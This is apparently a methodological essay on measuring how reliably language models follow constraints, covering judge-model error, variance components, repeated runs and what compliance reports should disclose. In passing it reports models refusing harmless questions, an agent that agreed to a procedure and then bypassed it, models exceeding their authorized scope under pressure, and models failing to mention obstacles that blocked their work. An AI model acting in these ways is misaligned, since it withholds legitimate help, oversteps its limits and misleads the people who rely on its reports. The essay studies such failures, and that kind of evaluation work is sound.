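Human graders aren't always more reliable than judge models. When judge models, experts and crowd workers graded the same set of summaries, the ratio of rater × system variance to the variance between systems was 0.07 to 0.13 for judge models, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. Song and colleagues found the reverse on essays, where trained examiners were more consistent than the models. A study therefore needs to check its human labels too, by having at least two people grade the same sample independently.

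### Tests of judges on constraints

Most of this evidence comes from judging quality or safety, but in *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested judges on whether a response satisfies a particular requirement. They first had people label 506 such checks, drawn from cases on which judge models had disagreed. When four judges agreed, their verdict matched the human label 96.6% of the time. When they disagreed, a majority vote was right 69.5% of the time, and the best single judge, OpenAI's o3, was right 79.9%.

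The remaining 3.4% of unanimous verdicts were errors that all four judges shared. A variance decomposition of those verdicts would have shown perfect agreement.

Pan and colleagues then built a larger set of 3,486 checks, leaving out those on which the four judges had initially agreed. On the harder part of this set, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 56.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 83.0% and o3 84.8%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on satisfied and violated requirements, so guessing would give 50%. These results overstate how often a judge would err on ordinary constraints, because the set leaves out the easy cases. Models also assigned the labels, and people agreed with only 85% of a sample of 160. Since o3 was one of the two models that settled the hardest labels, its own score is probably too high.

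Accuracy also varied with the type of constraint (all figures are percentages):

| Judge | Quantity limits | Format and structure | Style and tone | Role or persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 78.6 | 75.9 | 79.4 | 71.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.6 | 86.1 | 87.0 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4o | 68.7 | 66.8 | 79.0 | 72.0 |
| o3-mini | 88.6 | 84.9 | 79.0 | 77.6 |

GPT-4o judged tone more accurately than word counts and other quantities, while o3-mini was more accurate on quantities. Judges can therefore fail on explicit requirements as well as vague ones. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a judge checking whether a table row included a study's title, its F-test and its measure of industry diversification. These details were missing, but the judge passed the row because it contained other relevant ones. Other judges failed responses for breaking requirements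 that were not in the rubric.

The 12 judges in Pombal and colleagues' study agreed with IFEval's checking programs on 81% to 91% of verdicts. Some disagreements may come from errors in the programs. But when a judge and a word counter disagree about whether a text has 100 words, the judge is usually wrong, so code remains the better choice for anything it can count.

These errors make some judges much stricter than others. Pan and colleagues had three judges score the same responses from one small model. When each judge checked all the constraints in a prompt at once and gave no reasons, the model's compliance rate ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. When the judges checked one constraint at a time and explained each verdict, the range narrowed to 62% to 74%. A 12-point difference is still enough to change a claim about how often a model complies, even if every judge would rank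 the models in the same order.

The ceiling formula applies to constraints as well as quality judging, because it holds for any grader that treats some models differently from others, but the values 0.600 and 0.798 and the 43.9% from the safety verdicts do not carry over. Favouritism is not clearly weaker on explicit constraints, and the gaps in severity seem at least as serious. No published study appears to estimate the model × judge component for constraint satisfaction. Pombal and colleagues have suitable data because all 12 judges marked all 12 models on the same IFEval prompts. A variance decomposition of those verdicts would give the ceiling for one judge, and comparing the unanimous verdicts with a human recount would show how often all the judges were wrong together.

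## Pass/fail scores and repeated runs

Most compliance checks are scored pass or fail. The linear model behind the variance components in earlier sections assumes that effects add together and that chance variation is about the same size everywhere. Pass/fail scores violate both assumptions, especially when compliance is close to 100%.

If a model meets a constraint with probability p, and a pass scores 1 and a fail 0, the variance of a single score is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0475 when p is 95%, so chance produces about five times as much variance on a test that the model passes half the time as on one it passes 95% of the time.

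The total variance of a pass/fail score depends on the average pass rate, so the share due to any one source does too. If half the prompts have a pass rate five points above the average and the other half five points below it, the variance between prompts is 0.0025. That is 1% of the total when the average is 50%, but about 5% when the average is 95%.

*Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives the variance of an average score from n prompts with k runs each as

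Var(μ̂) = (μ − μ² − σ²) / nk + σ² / n

where μ is the average pass rate and σ² is the variance of the pass rates between prompts. The first term is due to chance, and more runs reduce it. The second shrinks only with more prompts.

When the average pass rate is 80%, the total variance of a single pass/fail score is always 0.16. All of that variance is chance if every prompt has a pass rate of 80%, and none of it is if the model always passes four fifths of the prompts and always fails the rest. If the variance in pass rate between prompts (σ²) is 0.06, a benchmark of 541 prompts, the size of IFEval, would have a standard error of 1.7 percentage points with one run per prompt, 1.1 with ten, and still 1.05 with an unlimited number.

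Repeated runs help more when comparing two models on the same prompts, because the comparison removes the difficulty that the models share. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that random variation between runs usually contributed more to the remaining error than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two typical models with about 50% accuracy had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant with one run and no pairing of results by question. Pairing alone or averaging over runs alone reduced this threshold to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4.

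### Percentage points and log-odds

Whether a constraint interacts with the model can depend on the unit in which the evaluator measures pass rates. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A pass rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 95% has 2.9 and 99% has 4.6. The table shows what happens when a constraint lowers the log-odds by 1:

| Pass rate without the constraint | Pass rate with it | Fall in percentage points |
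|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26.9% | 23.1 |
| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 |
| 99% | 97.3% | 1.7 |

If these were three models, an analysis in log-odds would show no interaction between model and constraint, while one in percentage points would show a large one. The reverse can also happen. If a constraint lowers every model's score by five percentage points, a model at 50% drops to 45% and a model at 99% drops to 94%, but their log-odds fall by 0.2 and 1.8, respectively.

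Some interactions appear in both pass rates and log-odds. In the tests by Purpura and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B did better than Qwen3 8B at arranging text as a list with dashes but worse at keeping to two or three paragraphs. Converting pass rates to log-odds never changes their order, so it cannot remove this reversal. When one model only loses more points than another, the difference may arise because the stronger model is close to 100%. The same doubt applies to interference between constraints and tasks if the evidence is that a word limit lowers pass rates by more points on hard questions than on easy ones.

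Percentage points are better for predicting how many responses will fail. On 10,000 requests, the constraint in the table would cause about 2,300 extra failures for the weakest model and 170 for the strongest. Log-odds are more useful for comparing a constraint's effect across models, because they do not compress differences near 100%.

### The safety verdicts on both scales

Messing analysed the verdicts of three judge models on both scales in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. The figures are percentages of the variance due to random effects:

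| Component | Linear model | Log-odds model |
|---|---|---|
| Item × judge | 44.2 | 87.0 |
| Residual | 28.5 | 1.8 |
| Item, within a hazard category | 17.9 | 7.2 |
| Hazard category | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Item × prompt | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Others | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The item × judge share doubles because 94% of the verdicts were "safe". Near 100%, tiny differences in percentage points are large in log-odds, so going from 99% to 99.99% is about as big a step as from 50% to 99%. The residual variance in the log-odds model is fixed by convention at π²/3, or 3.29, which is the variance of the logistic distribution on which the model is based.

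If 3.29 is 1.8% of the total, the item × judge component is about 159, with a standard deviation of nearly 13. An increase of one standard deviation would raise a response's chance of a "safe" verdict from 50% to more than 99.999%. This implies that each judge almost always passes a given response or almost always fails it. Each judge classified each response only 120 times, far too few to distinguish 99.9% from 99.999%, so the exact size of the component means little.

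Item × judge is the largest component on both scales, and item × prompt is small on both. Both scales therefore support the conclusion that judges disagree about particular responses and that rewording their instructions matters much less. Messing also writes that the components rank the same on both scales, but the residual drops from second place to fourth, so whether chance is a major source of variance depends on the scale.

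The 44% and 87% shares depend on the test's pass rate as well as on the judges. Messing prefers the linear model because decision-study formulas need components in score units, and considers it adequate for pass rates between 30% and 70%. Strong models often exceed that range, meeting more than 90% of a benchmark's constraints, so compliance studies should check their results on both scales.

### Generalized linear mixed models

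Messing's log-odds analysis used a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). For compliance, with the symbols from the linear model, it is

log[p / (1 − p)] = μ + m + t + c + f + mt + mc + …

Here p is the probability that a particular response passes. The effects add on the log-odds scale, and the random effects follow normal distributions whose variances the software estimates. The equation has no residual term because p determines the chance variance of the score, which is p(1 − p).

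A GLMM can also estimate the average effect of one change. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) used one to test whether models do worse on altered versions of mathematics questions. The GLMM included a fixed effect for whether a question was altered and a random effect for each question template, since results from the same template are not independent. A compliance study could compare prompts with and without a ban on commas in the same way. If the ban lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 1, the odds would fall to 37% of their value without the ban.

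In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommended GLMMs as one tool for AI evaluation in its report AI 800-3. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) applied GLMMs to 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. They distinguish benchmark accuracy, performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, performance on all similar questions that the benchmark could have included. In generalizability theory, questions are a fixed facet for benchmark accuracy and a random facet for generalized accuracy.

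The choice between benchmark and generalized accuracy affects the confidence interval more than the estimate. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. For generalized accuracy, the generalized linear mixed model gave estimates similar to the simple average, with narrower confidence intervals.

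The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as normally distributed question difficulty. To convert the results back to percentages, an evaluator has to convert each question's log-odds to a pass rate before averaging. If a model has pass rates of 50% and 99% on two questions, its average pass rate is 74.5%, but converting its average log-odds gives 91%.

Keller and colleagues also separate the variance between questions from the variance across repeated answers to the same question. This reveals a difference between two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which the models averaged about 83%. "Penguins in a Table" asks questions about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether an argument is valid. On the penguin task, results were more consistent for each question but varied more between questions.

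Because the two tasks have the same average score, the total variance of a single score is about 0.14 on both, so the task with more variance between questions has less within them. Extra runs would therefore improve the estimate more for "Formal Fallacies", while extra questions matter more for the penguin task. A user who asks again is also more likely to see the result change on a logic question than on a penguin question.

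### How much results vary between runs

Published estimates of run-to-run variation conflict much less than they seem to. In *EVA-Bench*, the benchmark for voice agents, differences between runs made up 40–80% of the variance in judge-scored measures. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) attributes only about 1% of the variance to repeated runs. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Picanço Lima Gomes and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's overall score typically varied by less than half a percentage point between runs.

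Potatmitis and colleagues ran 12 models and ten reasoning strategies (procedures such as searching through a tree of partial answers) 30 times on each of six benchmarks. They assigned variance first to benchmarks, systems, items and their interactions, then to repeats and the amount of text generated. Repeats accounted for 0.6% of the variance when they compared models and 1.2% when they compared strategies, while 26.7% and 24.8%, respectively, remained unexplained.

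Their repeat effect measures whether a whole run went better or worse than the others. If a model solves one question only in the first run and another only in the second, both runs have the same average, so the repeat effect is zero and the changes count toward the unexplained quarter. The run component in *EVA-Bench* consists of changes within individual scenarios, so its 40–80% is closest to the unexplained quarter rather than the 1%.

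The repeat effect is so small because scores are averaged over many questions. If chance accounts for 25% of the variance of a single result and affects each question independently, then averaging over 100 questions reduces the variance due to chance to a hundredth of that, or 0.25% of the variance of a single result.

The studies also divide the variance due to chance by different totals. *EVA-Bench* fitted a separate model to each of four voice agents, so its total excluded differences between agents. *ReasonBENCH* pooled systems of very different ability, with the models' average scores ranging from 0.23 to 0.76, which increases the total and reduces the share due to chance. The same effect appears in *EVA-Bench*'s measure of turn-taking. Runs accounted for 78–93% of the variance when each agent was analyzed separately, but the residual was 23–32% in a second analysis that included differences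 between agents.

Run-to-run variance can also be small even when it makes up a large share of the total. For one of the agents, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live, it made up 100% of the variance on conversation completion and 58% on task completion. But the total variance was 0.043 on conversation completion and 0.249 on task completion, so run-to-run variance was over three times as large on task completion.

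Some of the gap is probably real. A voice agent holds a conversation with a simulated caller, so one different reply early on can change the rest of the conversation, and any inconsistency in the caller also counts as variation between runs. A short answer to a single question has fewer chances to diverge.

Shaik and colleagues measured how much whole-benchmark scores vary when answering and grading are repeated. Three commercial systems answered 120 questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, and three judge models checked the answers against 5,414 individual claims. Each system answered every question three times, and the judges graded each set of answers three times. The standard deviation of the overall score was 0.25 to 0.45 percentage points between sets of answers and 0.15 to 0.18 points between gradings of the same answers.

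Individual results could vary considerably despite these small figures. If the 5,414 verdicts varied independently, GPT-5.5 Thinking's standard deviation of 0.45 points would require a chance variance of about 0.11 per verdict, or 45% of the total variance at its 59% accuracy. The true share is probably lower because each answer determines about 45 verdicts, which tend to change together. The standard deviation is also very imprecise because it is based on only three runs.

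Both *EVA-Bench* and the Office study found more variation between responses than between repeated gradings of the same response. In similar studies, the budget is therefore better spent on new responses than on having the same judges grade again. Neither study measured constraints such as word limits, so a compliance study still needs its own repeats.

### Hard tasks and unlucky runs

Confusing variation between tasks with variation between runs can make a failure predictor look much better than it is. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that try to predict, while an AI agent is working, whether it will fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random failed run gets a higher risk score than a random successful one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

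In one example, an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that assigns a failure risk of 0.1 to every run of the first task and 0.9 to every run of the second has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because all ten runs have the same score. The scores reflect which task is harder but contain no information about the run in progress.

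Real datasets contain thousands of tasks, so almost every pair of failed and successful runs comes from different tasks. In the main datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, more than 99.93% of these pairs came from different combinations of model and task. A predictor that used only the failure rate of each combination reached an AUROC of up to 0.945. Within a task, monitors that used the early part of a run had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55, although they improved later in the run. Stopping runs early saved enough computing to be worthwhile only at an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93.

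A monitor for compliance errors could have the same weakness. If it flags every prompt that asks for exactly 300 letters, it will correctly predict many failures without detecting which responses have the wrong length. Testing it on several responses to the same prompt would reveal this.

The share of tasks with both successes and failures depends on the number of runs as well as on how inconsistent the model is. A task with a 90% success rate gives mixed results 18% of the time with two runs and 65% of the time with ten. Comparisons between studies with different numbers of runs should therefore use estimated chance variances instead.

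### One run per prompt

Many evaluations run each combination of model, task, constraint and phrasing only once, so they cannot separate the highest-order interaction from chance. Using a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) does not solve this. The model calculates the chance variance from the pass probability p, but one pass or fail per combination is not enough to show whether p is 90% for every combination or varies between them. An analysis that leaves out the highest-order interaction treats its effect as chance.

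Two runs are enough to estimate the average chance variance. They disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average chance variance is half the share of combinations on which the two runs disagree. In the study design proposed earlier, 800 of the 3,200 prompts given to the models get a second response. If 12% of those pairs disagree, the chance variance is 0.06, with a standard error of about 0.006. At an average pass rate of 80%, the total variance is 0.16, and the remaining 0.10 comes from the models, the prompts and their interactions.

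Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always chooses the most probable next word, requires fewer runs but can hide chance variance. If every run gives the same output, the measured variance is zero, but only because the evaluator has fixed one of the possible responses. A model that would keep to the limit in 60% of ordinary runs might now pass every time, while one that would do so in 40% might always fail. A modest difference in probability would then look like a complete reversal, and the evaluator would attribute the difference to the prompt.

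A result obtained at a lower temperature also applies only to that setting. Wang points out that lowering the temperature can change the average score, and that its benefit holds only for exactly the same model. Users who receive randomly sampled responses need to know how often those responses follow the instructions.

Runs at temperature zero are not always identical. Potatmitis and colleagues tested three reasoning strategies on three benchmarks at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. Scores varied between runs about as much at 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more. They suggest that the causes include how providers batch requests and randomness in the strategies themselves. Those strategies call a model many times, so a single short response may be more stable. An evaluator can check this by sending the same prompts twice. Repeated runs meant to estimate how often users will see a compliance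 error should use the same temperature that users will get.

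## What it takes to claim that a model reliably follows constraints

Developers usually publish compliance as a single percentage, and readers apply it to their own requests. But getting from "the model scored 95% on a compliance benchmark" to "the model reliably follows users' constraints" takes four premises:

1. The grader was right about which responses complied.
2. The phrasing of the prompts made little difference.
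3. The tested constraints represent the ones that users give.
4. The average describes each request.

Even if all four hold, the conclusion depends on what "reliably" means.

### Two meanings of reliability

The generalizability coefficient measures how reliable a test is, meaning whether it would rank the same models in nearly the same order with other items. This kind of reliability neither implies nor follows from a model being reliable in the everyday sense of rarely failing.

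Suppose three models comply 10%, 50% and 99% of the time, and each answers 100 prompts, with chance as the only source of error. The variance between models is 0.199 and the error variance is about 0.001, so the reliability coefficient is 0.99. The test ranks the models almost perfectly, even though one of them fails nine times out of ten. If the rates were instead 97%, 97.5% and 98%, the variance between models would be 0.000025, the error variance would be 0.00024, and the coefficient would be 0.09. The ranking would be mostly chance, but any of the three models would fail only about one request in 40.

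Many users don't need a ranking. They have a required level, such as 90% compliance, and want to know which models reach it. Robert Brennan and Michael Kane proposed an index for this purpose in 1977, for school tests that pupils either pass or fail:

Φ(λ) = [σ²(m) + (μ − λ)²] / [σ²(m) + (μ − λ)² + σ²(Δ)]

Here λ is the required level, μ is the average of the models' universe scores, and σ²(Δ) is absolute error. If the required level equals the average, the middle term disappears and the index is the ordinary dependability coefficient. The further the level is from the average, the easier it is to tell which side of it a model is on, and the higher the index. For the three models between 97% and 98%, the same 100 prompts give these values:

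| Required level | Φ(λ) |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.96 |
| 95% | 0.73 |
| 97.5% | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.51 |

The test that could hardly rank these models can show quite dependably that they exceed 90%. (An evaluator who estimates μ from the data should subtract the estimate's sampling variance from the squared difference, because chance alone would make that squared difference positive.) A high index can also mean that the models clearly fall short. If all three complied half the time, the index for a 90% requirement would be 0.98.

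The index describes a group of models. For one model, the evaluator can check whether the confidence interval for its compliance rate lies entirely above the required level, but testing a strict requirement takes many prompts. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than 1% of the time, the evaluator would need it to pass every one of 299 randomly chosen prompts.

### The grader and the phrasing

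Small grading errors matter more as compliance rises. If a grader passes 30% of violations and never fails a compliant response, an observed score of 95% means a true rate of 92.9%, so the model breaks constraints about 40% more often than the score indicates. If the grader instead catches every violation but wrongly fails 5% of compliant responses, the same score means a true rate of 100%.

*Inverse IFEval* reports that its judge models agreed with expert labels 88% of the time. Choosing the best judge for each type of instruction and rewriting the judges' prompts raised agreement to 98%. The remaining 2% error rate is small compared with the roughly 25% of instructions that the best models failed on that benchmark, but it would be two fifths as large as the failure rate on a test where a model scores 95%. Zhou and Shbita report that on ComplexBench, another instruction-following benchmark,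 scores for the same outputs varied by up to 2% when the same judge graded them again.

The answer key can also be wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer service simulation. They kept only 26 of the 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found wrong labels or ambiguous instructions in the other 24. The agents' accuracy was clearly higher on the 26 verified tasks than on the full set.

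The same study tested the premise about phrasing by having GPT-4o write five paraphrases of every task. Sensitivity to the paraphrases varied substantially between models, so evidence that one model tolerates rewording does not carry over to another. The latest models showed only modest improvements. The measure of sensitivity was also lenient, because it divides accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original prompts and caps the result at 1. A model that failed ten tasks it had previously solved and solved ten it had previously failed would get a perfect score. IFEval++ avoids this problem, but most of its variants change more than the wording.

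### The constraints that users give

A benchmark average depends on the mix of constraints in the benchmark. A model that meets 99% of formatting constraints and 75% of length constraints would score 95% on a benchmark where five sixths of the prompts concern formatting and the rest concern length. A user who sends equal numbers of both kinds would see 87% compliance from the same model, and one who only sets word limits would see 75%.

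Real differences between types of instruction can be much larger. On *Inverse IFEval*, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B followed 85% of English instructions to write code without comments but only 33% of those to give deliberately incorrect answers. OpenAI's o3 had the best overall scores, 75.7% in English and 76.5% in Chinese. These scores show that strong results on ordinary formatting constraints don't extend to every kind of instruction. They don't estimate what users experience, however. *Inverse IFEval* compares its instructions to IQ test questions, which measure an ability without resembling daily life.

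An evaluator can do better with a record of how often users ask for each type of constraint. Weighting the compliance rates by those frequencies gives an average for that group of users, though it covers only the types that the benchmark includes.

### Instructions that leave no trace in the output

Some of the missing constraints concern how a model should work. A user might tell an agent to open 50 files one at a time, or to remove personal data before analysing a document. The final report could look the same whether or not the agent complied, so a program that reads only the report, as IFEval's programs do, cannot check this.

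Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, checked such instructions in logs of the tools that models used. In the main experiment, six models each handled a set of 50 files ten times under each of four wordings. The table shows the percentage compliance with reading the files individually:

| Model | "Check these files" | "Deadline tomorrow" | "As a senior auditor" | "Do NOT batch read" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
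| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 100 | 31 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 70 | 60 | 93 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 48 | 62 | 0 |

Shin's main results are the column of zeros and the finding that Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten sessions and then bypassed it each time. But "check these files" does not forbid reading them in one batch, so unless another part of the prompt did, a model that used a batch call broke no explicit constraint. The deadline also raised compliance for every model, which is odd because a deadline should encourage shortcuts. The four wordings may therefore have differed in more than tone.

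The last column, which shows results under an explicit ban on batch reading, is a fairer test. Four of the six models complied 90% to 100% of the time, but Llama complied only 10% of the time and GPT-4o never did. Averaging the six models would hide this difference.

Another experiment provides stronger evidence of non-compliance. Shin told the models to find personal data, mask it and only then analyse the text. Only 4% of sessions followed that order, even though the models had no batch tool to use as a shortcut. When the instruction was to record a reason for each decision, compliance was 97%. Shin attributes the difference to training that rewards detailed text and ignores the order of the steps. The results fit that explanation, but the experiments did not vary the training reward, and recording reasons may be easier. The models are also old, and a single correction fixed the file-reading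 failures in all 30 sessions that tested it.

Nine people who saw only the models' text tried to identify which sessions had complied. By majority vote, they recognized none of the 15 compliant sessions. Random guessing among the three categories would have found about five, so the raters probably leaned towards another answer. Judge models given the same text were right 40% to 53% of the time on average. Shin argues that no reader can fully recover what the agent did from the text alone. This is true whenever an agent can write the same text after different actions, although the judges' results suggest that the text contains some information. Evaluators therefore need tool logs to support a claim about instructions of this kind, and those without logs should limit their claims to constraints on the output.

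### What an average hides

The last premise is that 95% on average means something close to 95% on each request. Suppose every prompt has ten variants and 95% of a model's responses pass. If each response has the same chance of passing and failures are independent, the model passes all ten variants for about 60% of prompts (0.95¹⁰). If the same prompts fail in every variant, it passes all ten for 95% of prompts. The share could be as low as 50%, because there is an average of half a failure per prompt, and half the prompts would be affected if no prompt failed more than once.

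On IFEval++, GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it passed all ten versions in only 78.4% of cases. If every version had a 95.9% pass rate and failures were independent, it would have passed all ten in 0.959¹⁰ = 66% of cases. If the same cases failed every time, the figure would be 95.9%. The actual result falls between these limits, which suggests that failures cluster in certain cases. This calculation assumes that the variants are as easy as the originals. If they are harder, the average pass rate over all ten versions is below 95.9%, both limits are lower, and the failures are more clustered than they appear.

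Confusing a model's average score with its score for passing all ten versions of a prompt makes the model look more sensitive to wording than it is. Zhou and Shbita write that rewording can lower IFEval scores by up to 61.8%. That figure closely matches the drop from the original-prompt score to the all-ten score for the least reliable model in IFEval++, and much of such a drop would occur even if wording had no effect.

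Whether failures cluster also determines what a user can do about them. If every request has an independent 5% chance of failure, software that detects a violation and retries once will succeed 99.75% of the time. If one request in 20 always fails, retrying doesn't help, but the developer can find those requests and fix the cause. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers from the agent study, also distinguishes failures on a fixed set of tasks from failures that vary from run to run.

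### Sixteen successes in a row

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions that are easy for people, using both repeated runs and variants of each question. The benchmark has 136 families of four prompts, each with an original and three variants that keep the logic but may change the answer. Each model answered every prompt six times. For each prompt, the researchers calculated the probability that four answers chosen at random from the six would all be correct. This probability is 1 if all six answers are correct, but 1/3 if five are, because only five of the 15 possible sets of four leave out the wrong answer. Multiplying the probabilities for the four prompts gives the probability of 16 correct answers in a family, four for each prompt.

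The table shows the five best models, with Claude Opus 5.5 for comparison. All figures are percentages.

| Model | One try | Four tries at one prompt | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |

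The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 tries had to be correct. Differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 had to be correct, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

The columns also show where failures cluster. If GPT-6.2 Astra's failures were independent, it would pass all four tries at one prompt 91.5% of the time. It actually did so 97.5% of the time, almost the same as its rate for one try, so when it fails a prompt it nearly always fails it again. Across the four prompts of a family, independence would give 0.975⁴ = 90.4%, close to the actual 92.4%, so failing one prompt is only weak evidence that the model will fail its close relatives. A user of this model would usually gain nothing by asking again,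 but might well succeed with a slightly different question. Other models' results were less repeatable. On average, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed all six times and half from prompts with mixed results.

These results don't isolate the effect of phrasing, because the variants can change the question as well as the words. Kelly and colleagues also found that models tended to fail the same prompt within a family. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Such shared failures suggest that the item is harder, more than that each model is reacting to particular words.

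The 86% figure also doesn't estimate how consistently models handle everyday requests, because the researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model on a test panel had failed it at least once. Most of the 18 models in the results came out later, which reduces the problem but does not make the prompts a random sample. A second model checked the grading of the failed answers and found that about 3% might be defensible, but it did not review the passes.

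Only 13 of the benchmark's 136 families test constraints, and errors in visual perception caused 73% of all wrong answers. Results on the constraint families still show that a compliance score measured at one model setting can be badly wrong for users of another. Increasing reasoning effort from low to the highest level tested raised the 16-try score on these families by an average of 28.5 points across the 18 models, compared with 1.9 points for counting objects. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% at the highest effort and 57.2% at low effort on the wider group of mathematical and symbolic tasks, which includes the constraint families.

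### Consistency and compliance in agents

Rabanser and colleagues asked whether agents had become more reliable as they became more accurate. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 26 airline customer service tasks and on 165 tasks from GAIA, which require browsing the web and working with files. Each agent attempted each task five times. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the period, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely any on GAIA.

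Their measure of consistent outcomes is

C = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed on a task. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five. An agent that failed everything would be perfectly consistent, so the measure has to accompany a success rate. It also depends on the number of runs. With five runs, an agent that succeeded half the time at random would score 0.2 on average, because five results can never split evenly.

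The slow progress that Rabanser and colleagues report is in an overall score that averages consistency, robustness and the agent's ability to predict its own failures, so it does not apply directly to constraints. Consistency includes whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of computing across runs, which many users don't care about. Rabanser and colleagues report compliance separately so that an average cannot hide rare but serious violations, and the newest models did much better on compliance than older ones.

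A judge model measured compliance by reading the full record of each customer service conversation and looking for violations, such as changing a booking without authority or failing to verify the customer's identity. This can reveal process errors that the final message would not. However, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which may be a task failure rather than a compliance error if the agent knew the rule and got the arithmetic wrong. The study therefore supports the claim that recent agents break fewer of these rules, as one judge model interprets them, but it does not establish how often the same agents keep to a word limit.

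### Three statements from OpenAI

Developers vary different conditions when they test instruction following, so their claims support different conclusions. OpenAI described one such test in its September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra. The test gives models difficult or impossible tasks and checks whether they exceed their authorized scope. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%.

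This comparison changes the model but keeps the test the same, so it is good evidence that the newer model respects limits on its scope much better under this kind of pressure. The number of cases determines how close to zero we can say the true violation rate is. No violations in 100 independent cases would be compatible with a rate of up to 3%, and none in 1,000 with a rate of up to 0.3%. The result covers one family of constraints, so it does not establish a violation rate for instructions in general.

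OpenAI made a broader claim for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, saying that the model's slides, spreadsheets and documents follow users' templates more closely, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). This claim compares models without giving a compliance rate, so it would be true whether the share of templates followed rose from 60% to 70% or from 98% to 99%. OpenAI also reported a score 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra's on Agents' Last Exam, but that benchmark tests multistep professional work as a whole, so the gain can't be converted into a compliance rate.

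OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that, in two tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Since both the model and the instructions affected the omission rate, the results support a claim about the model together with those instructions. A company that uses the model in its own software would have to test it again.

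### What a report should disclose

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft voluntary guidance on running benchmarks and reporting results. In their comment on the draft, the Princeton researchers recommended that evaluators release transcripts and report how results vary between runs of each task and when the prompt changes. They also argued that nobody should present a single run as proof of reliable capability, and that a claim should state whether a person will check the output. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone.

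For a claim about constraints, a report needs to include:

- the exact model, system prompt, tools, temperature and reasoning effort;
- where the tasks and constraints came from, with a compliance rate for each type of constraint;
- the phrasings, and who checked that they ask for the same thing;
- the number of runs, with both the average pass rate and the share of requests that passed every time;
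- the grader, and its error rates on a human-checked sample of passes as well as failures;
- a separate score for task content;
- the variance components and their intervals, if the report ranks models or generalizes beyond the tested conditions.

The share of requests that pass every time means little without the number of attempts, because passing all ten versions of a prompt is a different standard from passing all 16 tries in a family.

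An adequate statement can still be short. Here is an invented one:

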